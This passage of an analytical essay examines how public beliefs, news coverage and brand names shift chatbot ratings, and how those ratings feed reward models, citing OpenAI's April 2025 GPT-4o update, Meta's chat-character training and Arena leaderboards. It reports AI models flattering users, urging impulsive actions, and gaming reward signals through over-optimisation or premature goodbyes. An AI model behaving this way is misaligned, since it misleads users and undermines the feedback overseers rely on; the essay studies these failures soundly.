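The posts came from 6,270 accounts, which posted nearly ten times each on average, and the hashtag selects for people who wanted the model back. The posts are a good record of the campaigners' arguments, but they can't show how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's users. Many of the arguments weren't about the models' answers. For example, a user who objected to losing GPT-4o without notice could still have thought GPT-5 was the better model.

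A blind test can't measure attachment to a model, because it starts from an empty conversation. Someone who had worked on a novel with GPT-4o for a year lost a familiar partner, and an unnamed model with no shared history wouldn't replace it even if it wrote the same way.

The evidence for disappointed expectations is stronger after the launch of GPT-4o than after GPT-5. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the share of posts about an "expectation gap" rose by 19.4 percentage points after GPT-4o launched in May 2024, the largest rise of any theme in their data, because OpenAI had demonstrated voice and video features that most people couldn't use yet. Many users were therefore disappointed at first by the model they later fought to keep. After GPT-5, the themes that grew most were removed features, forced upgrades, inconsistent behaviour and a sense that performance had declined. High hopes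 may have contributed to the sense of decline, but users were mostly writing about what they had lost.

The timing of the #keep4o posts also suggests that hype wasn't the main cause. They first peaked in August 2025 and reached their highest level in February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Disappointment with a much-advertised launch can't easily explain the second peak.

OpenAI could have separated the effect of the announcement from the effect of the new model with the A/B tests it already runs. Before announcing GPT-5, it could have moved two random groups of users to it and told only one group that they were getting a major new model. Any difference in thumbs ratings between these groups would come from what users were told. Comparing the uninformed group with a third group, still on GPT-4o, would show how much the change of model mattered.

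### Favourable coverage and new users

If bad news can lower ratings, good news might raise them, but clear cases are hard to find. DeepSeek looks like a promising one. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that impressed engineers with its ability and low price, and public interest exploded. Yet among the releases that Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared, R1 had the worst change in sentiment. These are the changes for four of them, in percentage points:

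| Release | Share of positive posts | Share of negative posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 |

Posts about DeepSeek's models rose from 119 before the release to 2,253 after it. Many new users couldn't get in because the servers were overloaded, and others complained about censorship. Posts that compared R1 with rival models were more positive. The coverage may well have raised people's opinion of the model while also attracting so many users that the service got worse.

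Later app reviews don't settle the question. In Hossain and colleagues' data, DeepSeek averaged 3.87 stars between September 2025 and May 2026, slightly above ChatGPT. But these reviews began eight months after the excitement, and there are no earlier ones to compare them with.

Claude also received a burst of favourable coverage after the Pentagon dispute. It became the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States on 28 February, as Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported. Not all of the rise was due to the weekend's news, since Claude had ranked 124th a month earlier and, by Sensor Tower's figures, had made most of the climb by 22 February.

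Despite its new popularity, Claude averaged 3.19 stars from March to May, the lowest of the six apps, and 47.7% of its reviews were negative, although it also had a group of very enthusiastic users. Across all the apps, the angriest reviews were about advertising, trouble signing in, unreliable servers and subscription prices. Someone who downloads Claude to support Anthropic and then can't log in may leave a one-star review before reading any of its answers.

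The ten-word minimum lowers all these averages, because most of the reviews it removed, two thirds of the English total, were short praise. It removed far more of ChatGPT's reviews than of Claude's, so including the short ones would probably widen the gap between their averages. Claude's average might have been even lower without the good publicity, but these data include no figures from before March for comparison.

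The release of Claude 4 in May 2025 also made Claude Code available to everyone, and much of the praise was about using this new product. So Claude 4's success in the table isn't a case of good publicity raising ratings either.

### Tracking news and ratings over time

No published study seems to compare the amount or tone of news about a chatbot with its ratings over months or years. The Reddit studies come closest, but they measure what people write about and use product launches as their events. Dai and colleagues fitted a line to the share of posts on each topic and let its slope change only on the dates of twelve model releases:

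share(t) = β₀ + Σ γⱼ · max(0, t − τⱼ)

Here t is the day, τⱼ is the date of release j, and γⱼ is how much the slope changes after it. Before the release, max(0, t − τⱼ) is zero, so that release has no effect on the line. For posts about therapy and emotional attachment, the slope turned upwards at the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The researchers don't claim that the release caused the change, because OpenAI introduced other features around the same time, such as memory of past conversations.

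The same method could work for daily star ratings, with news stories in place of releases. It would suit a slow change in reputation better than a sudden jump like the one during the Pentagon protest. To handle a jump, the formula would need an extra term that lets the level change overnight.

The harder problem is that bad answers can cause bad news. In April 2025 users complained that an update had made GPT-4o absurdly flattering, newspapers reported it, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. Ratings and coverage could both have turned negative that week even if no newspaper influenced anyone's rating. A researcher who only correlated the two would then mistake the model's effect on ratings for an effect of the coverage.

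The most useful stories are therefore those unrelated to the chatbot's answers, such as a lawsuit, a boycott or a chief executive's political donation. For each one, researchers could compare the change in the app's star rating with the change for rival apps over the same days, and check that blind votes on the same model stayed level. Thumbs ratings from inside the app would also help. If those ratings had stayed level on 2 March 2026 while one-star reviews rose to 5,000, OpenAI would have had good evidence that people were using app store reviews to judge the company and thumbs ratings to judge the answers.

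## How ratings change models and public belief

Developers train models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and on side-by-side choices, which apply to particular answers. App-store stars rate the whole product, so they can't be used to teach a model which of its answers were good. If beliefs about AI affect the ratings used in training, those beliefs could change how later models behave, and people would then form new beliefs from using those models.

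### From a rating to a new model

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company can train on ChatGPT conversations that nobody rated, unless the user opts out. Its training data from people who have opted out therefore come only from conversations they cared enough to rate.

The company then trains a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, because training the chatbot requires scores for huge numbers of new answers that no person will read. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI uses a weighted combination of several such scores, which can include a prediction of users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

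Next, the company runs a live A/B test, and finally people there decide whether to release the model. The company can use ratings twice in this process, first to train the model and later to judge whether the training worked. If users reward flattery with thumbs-up ratings, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them, and a live test that counts the ratings will show an improvement.

### When a belief cancels out

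We can extend the earlier formula for ratings to training data:

label = q + n + g + e

As before, q is perceived quality and n is the shift due to the name. The new term, g, is a shift shared by a group of people at a particular time, as when users who have become used to better chatbots rate more strictly. The last term, e, is noise that varies from rating to rating.

When one person compares two answers from the same product, n and g both cancel:

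label_A − label_B = (q_A − q_B) + (e_A − e_B)

A reward model trained on such pairs can't learn the shared shifts either. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trains its social chatbots, and their main reward model learns by making this quantity small:

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

In this formula, x is the conversation so far, r is the score the reward model gives an answer, and σ turns the difference between the two answers' scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If fondness for a brand added five points to both scores, the probability would stay the same.

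Random disagreement among raters does surprisingly little damage to a reward model. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of answers. They trained one reward model on a randomly chosen annotator's verdict for every pair, and another only on pairs where all three agreed. Both models predicted unanimous verdicts about 71% of the time, though the first had more pairs to learn from. A reward model can average out random disagreements because they don't favor any particular direction, but it can't average out a shift that always goes the same way.

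A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so there is no second rating to subtract, and n and g stay in the label. This is harmless if every label contains the same shift, but it causes problems when a company pools labels with different shifts.

### A numerical case

Suppose a company runs two chatbot apps, one under a famous name and one under an unknown name, and collects 10,000 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from each. The answers are equally good and would earn 70% approval without a name, but the famous name raises approval by eight percentage points. Users don't care whether an answer contains a list. The famous app's model uses lists in 80% of its answers, and the other app's model uses them in 20%.

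| Source of the thumbs | Approval of answers with lists | Approval of answers without lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Famous app | 78% (8,000 answers) | 78% (2,000 answers) |
| Unknown app | 70% (2,000 answers) | 70% (8,000 answers) |
| Both together | 76.4% | 71.6% |

In the pooled data, lists seem to be worth 4.8 points. This false bonus equals the brand shift times the difference in how often the two models use lists, or 8 × (0.8 − 0.2). A reward model trained only on the text will score lists higher, and reinforcement learning will teach the next model to write more of them. Comparing answers within each app would remove the bonus, while collecting more ratings would only measure it more precisely.

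The same thing can happen when a company pools labels from different periods. On Arena, rejections of unchanged models rose by more than a point a month, so a shift of eight points could build up in well under a year. If the newer models also write shorter answers, the pooled thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings will make short answers look worse only because stricter people judged them. The company could detect the shift by keeping an unchanged model in its tests.

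Even when labels are pairwise comparisons, old ones can predict new choices poorly. A reward model that Nie and colleagues trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in its newest batch, but only 57.5% of those in December's. They suggest that each batch captured fairly distinct preferences. The conversations and the models had also changed, so the drop isn't clear evidence that the annotators' tastes changed.

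### Shifts that depend on the request

People's beliefs about AI also vary by task. They may rate answers leniently for research, which they think AI does well, and harshly for customer service. This shifts the scores of all answers to the same request equally, so it can't change which answer scores highest, but it can change which requests a company trains on.

Meta uses rejection sampling, in which a model writes several answers to a real user's message and a reward model picks the best. That answer becomes a training example only if its score passes a fixed threshold. If the reward model was trained on lenient ratings of research answers, more of those answers will pass, and the next model will train on more examples of research than of tasks that people judge harshly.

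Training on pairs doesn't fix this, because the reward model learns only the differences between answers to the same message, so the general level of its scores for each message is arbitrary. Nie and colleagues had this problem when they tried to find difficult messages by choosing those with the lowest average scores. Long conversations scored lower regardless of difficulty, so the selection contained four times too many role-play and romantic chats. Choosing messages whose answers differed most in score worked better.

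The formula also leaves out beliefs that change how carefully people read. These can affect training even when both answers carry the same brand name. Suppose one answer is correct and the other is wrong but more pleasant. People who check the facts choose the correct answer 90% of the time, and people who don't check choose it 40% of the time. If half the users check, the correct answer wins 65% of the votes. If trust in the company reduces that share to one in five, the correct answer wins 50%, and a reward model trained on these votes would not learn to prefer it.

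### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

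The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of memory. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A modest increase in the weight on thumbs ratings can make training favor a flattering answer over an honest one, even if the primary signal doesn't change. Suppose the primary signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. With a 20% weight on thumbs, the honest answer scores 0.74 overall and the flattering one 0.66. With a 40% weight, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. The two scores are equal at a weight of one third.

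OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, or a test of the same update without the thumbs signal, so it's unclear how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy. The company wrote that user feedback "likely" amplified the problem. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said more bluntly that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The checks before the release mostly looked good, and users in the live test seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said it felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. But the company hadn't asked its testers to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests that decide a launch measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

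### Belief about AI or a taste for agreement

The updated ChatGPT most likely did well in the live test because people enjoy it when a chatbot agrees with them. Beliefs about OpenAI can't easily explain the result, since both groups were using ChatGPT. Hype can't have raised the new version's ratings either, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and so didn't promote it.

Beliefs about AI could still make flattery more effective. Praise means more from someone who seems knowledgeable and impartial, so a person who thinks ChatGPT judges business plans objectively may be delighted to hear that theirs is brilliant. Someone who expects it to praise every plan would probably care less. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same flattering answer and telling a random half that the chatbot praises almost everything. If the warning lowered the ratings, people's preference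 for agreement would depend partly on a false belief about the chatbot.

It is also unclear why users in the test liked a model that caused such an outcry. Flattery may be pleasant at first but become unbearable with repetition, which would fit OpenAI's explanation that it paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Or most users may have kept liking the update while a minority complained. Thumbs ratings from the days after the release might settle the question, but OpenAI has not published them.

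OpenAI used feedback from users to discover the problem. Written complaints may have been more informative than thumbs ratings, since a thumbs-up can't show that an answer was pleasant but untrue.

### Why Meta kept thumbs out of reinforcement learning

Meta found similar problems in its chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the model, developed between January 2024 and April 2025. They trained their main reward model on paid annotators' choices between two answers. They also trained smaller models to predict user actions, such as pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down, sending a heart, or continuing the conversation within ten minutes.

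In a small study, the thumbs-up predictor largely agreed with the main reward model about which versions were better. Even so, Nie and colleagues found it unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, for these reasons:

- Users often skip the rating when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and press thumbs-up on the final answer. The predictor therefore prefers long answers to useful questions.
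- Users typically press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when both sides are saying things like "thank you" and "have a good night". The predictor learns to reward flattery.
- The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down varies a lot by type of request, for example between romantic role play and image generation. The predictor can do well by recognising the type and ignoring how good the answer is.
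- The predictor pays too much attention to how satisfied the user already seemed in earlier messages.

A model can easily exploit users' tendency to give more thumbs-up at the end of a conversation. If users give a thumbs-up to 1% of answers in the middle and 4% at the end, an answer that sounds like a goodbye may get a high score at any point. The model could learn to wrap up politely when the user still needs help.

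Of the four problems, the uneven ratios come closest to being an effect of belief. Users may expect more from an image generator than from a flirtatious character, or they may be more willing to thank a character they have chatted with for an hour. Nie and colleagues didn't try to separate these explanations. The other three problems concern when people press the button and what the conversation was like, so they would arise even if nobody had any opinions about AI.

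Meta still uses the models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but only as extra scores when it ranks answers for rejection sampling. This limits the damage because rejection sampling can only select from answers the model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can push the model further at every step towards whatever raises the score.

Chatbots can develop bad habits that ratings didn't cause. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before their reward model scored it, so emojis couldn't raise the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Someone who saw only the finished chatbot might have concluded that its emojis reflected what users liked.

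Meta also aimed for engagement rather than good answers. It judged each version by how regularly people used the characters (engagement breadth) and how much their users chatted with them (engagement depth). Version 7 scored 50.5% on a hard mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for Meta's general-purpose model of the same size. The lower score is reasonable for a chat character, but it shows that a model can become more engaging while getting worse at maths.

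### The failure of version 12

Version 12 was one of Meta's few setbacks. In the live test, engagement breadth barely changed and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Meta tracks how often its reward models score a new version's answers higher than the old version's. The reward model trained on users' conversations scored version 12 higher in 70.7% of cases, well above the usual 50–65%, but another, trained on conversations inside the company, scored it higher in only 43.7%.

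Nie and colleagues blame over-optimisation. A reward model only estimates what people like, so training that pushes hard for high scores will produce answers that the reward model overrates. If a model writes 16 equally good answers and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 1.8 points too high on average. Version 12's answers were full of emojis, which its reward model may have overrated.

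This would happen even if every rating were fair, so version 12 isn't evidence about people's beliefs. Meta now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between its two reward models, as a warning. Later versions did better, and version 14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

### What developers have said since

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI announced that it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, but it gave no details of the new method. It added that it cares less about how much time people spend in the app than about whether they get what they came for, and that it tracks whether they return each day, week or month.

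A single compliment from a chatbot can win a thumbs-up more easily than a return visit, but people may also return out of habit or loneliness. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies' live tests probably favour models that keep users over models that help them, because helpfulness is harder to measure and less directly tied to earnings. The post presents this as a guess about OpenAI, though it fits Meta's stated goal for its characters well.

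Return visits can also reflect beliefs about the company. The effects of these beliefs cancel out when users are randomly assigned to models, but if a company compares March with February, a boycott in March could make a good model look like a failure.

In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI to improve ChatGPT. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, reported that he wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, reported that Altman also called for "better use of user signals" in his memo. Tangermann takes this to mean more engagement, even at the risk of more flattery. The phrase could equally mean better filtering of the feedback, and we can't tell from it which signals OpenAI went on to use.

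OpenAI still uses paid raters rather than relying on user feedback alone. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) found that the company was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticise the replies. Internal documents show that the contractors were training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

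A contractor is probably less swayed by flattery than the user, because the praise is for someone else's business plan. The company can also give all its contractors the same written standard, which should reduce the shifts in ratings between groups and periods. But contractors have to guess what the user wanted, and they bring their own beliefs about AI to the job.

### Leaderboards in launches, news and betting markets

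Ratings also influence the public through leaderboards, because developers advertise their ranks. When Meta launched Llama 4, for example, it advertised the Arena score of a version it never released. Some developers treat a high rank as a goal in itself. In the "code red" memo, Altman wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena", and Tangermann reports that the plan involved making ChatGPT's models more personable.

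The memo is good evidence that a leaderboard can affect a company's priorities, but weaker evidence that the leaderboard caused the "code red". According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), OpenAI declared it two weeks after Google released a widely praised model that outperformed OpenAI's best. OpenAI would have had reason to worry about that model even if there had been no arena.

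Journalists also report arena rankings. Tangermann's article, for example, introduces Arena to general readers as a place where OpenAI's staff follow their competition with Google. Nobody seems to have counted how often news reports mention arena ranks, or compared coverage of first-ranked models with coverage of those just behind. Ranking first plausibly brings a model more attention, but a model good enough to rank first would probably get a lot of attention anyway.

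Betting markets use Arena's leaderboard to define which model is best. The betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket both have markets on the best AI model at the end of December 2026. DeFi Rate explains that both sites will settle bets by Arena's text ranking without style control, so the ranking won't correct for any advantage from long, heavily formatted answers.

Struct's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of March* lists about $1 million in trades by 3,380 traders on one of these markets. Under the market's rules, a tie between Google and xAI would have gone to Google because G comes before X in the alphabet. Someone who saw only the odds that xAI would have "the best AI model" would not learn that "best" meant the average preference of people who vote on one website.

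It is unknown whether any of this changes public opinion. No survey appears to have asked people if they know about Arena, or tested whether seeing a model's rank changes what they expect of it. In a simple experiment, researchers could tell a random half of participants that a chatbot ranks first, give everyone the same answers to rate, and see whether hearing the rank raises ratings or makes people harder to please.

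### Leaderboards and the choice of a model

Interviews offer some evidence that rankings influence people who choose models for work. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) describes interviews with 18 City of Amsterdam employees, including data scientists, managers and policymakers. Even the technically skilled ones found existing leaderboards unintuitive and struggled to tell what a score would mean for their own projects. But they said that seeing raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the top model. They would then overlook others that might do the job equally well and fit the city's values better.

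People who can't interpret a score may rely on it more, because all they can understand is which model scored highest. But the staff interviewed were predicting their own behaviour and discussing benchmarks with fixed questions, such as MMLU, so their answers don't show how many would follow an arena ranking.

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers, who distrusted leaderboards but still used them as rough guides. They preferred arenas to benchmarks with fixed questions, but chose models mainly on colleagues' advice. The language technology researchers felt pressure to compare their work with the top-ranked models, while those studying privacy or how people use computers reported none.

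Eight people are too few to show how common any of this is. The role of colleagues suggests that a ranking could influence people who never look at it, if one enthusiast checks Arena and recommends the top model to the rest of the office. It could also mean that rankings matter little because colleagues judge models by their own experience, and the interviews don't show which is more common.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds that benchmark leaderboards overstate the top model's score because luck helps a model reach first place, so buyers who choose it should expect some disappointment. Luck similarly helps the best-scoring of the models a company tests privately on Arena. The leading models also often have similar scores, so a much cheaper one may be good enough.

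Some publishers warn readers about these limits. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's arena, calls the arena's rankings indicative and notes that they depend on who takes part and what those people ask. The ministry updates the ranking every week and presents it as a tool for exploration and education. A buyer who sees only "first place" in a company's launch post won't see that warning.

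No published study seems to measure how many customers a model gains because of its rank. The link is plausible, but good models attract both votes and customers, so a correlation between rank and sales wouldn't establish it. Near ties would make a better test, because when two models are a point apart on Arena, chance largely decides which is listed first. Researchers could collect many such pairs and compare how much developers used each model over the following weeks. If the model listed first consistently gained more users, its rank would be the likely cause.
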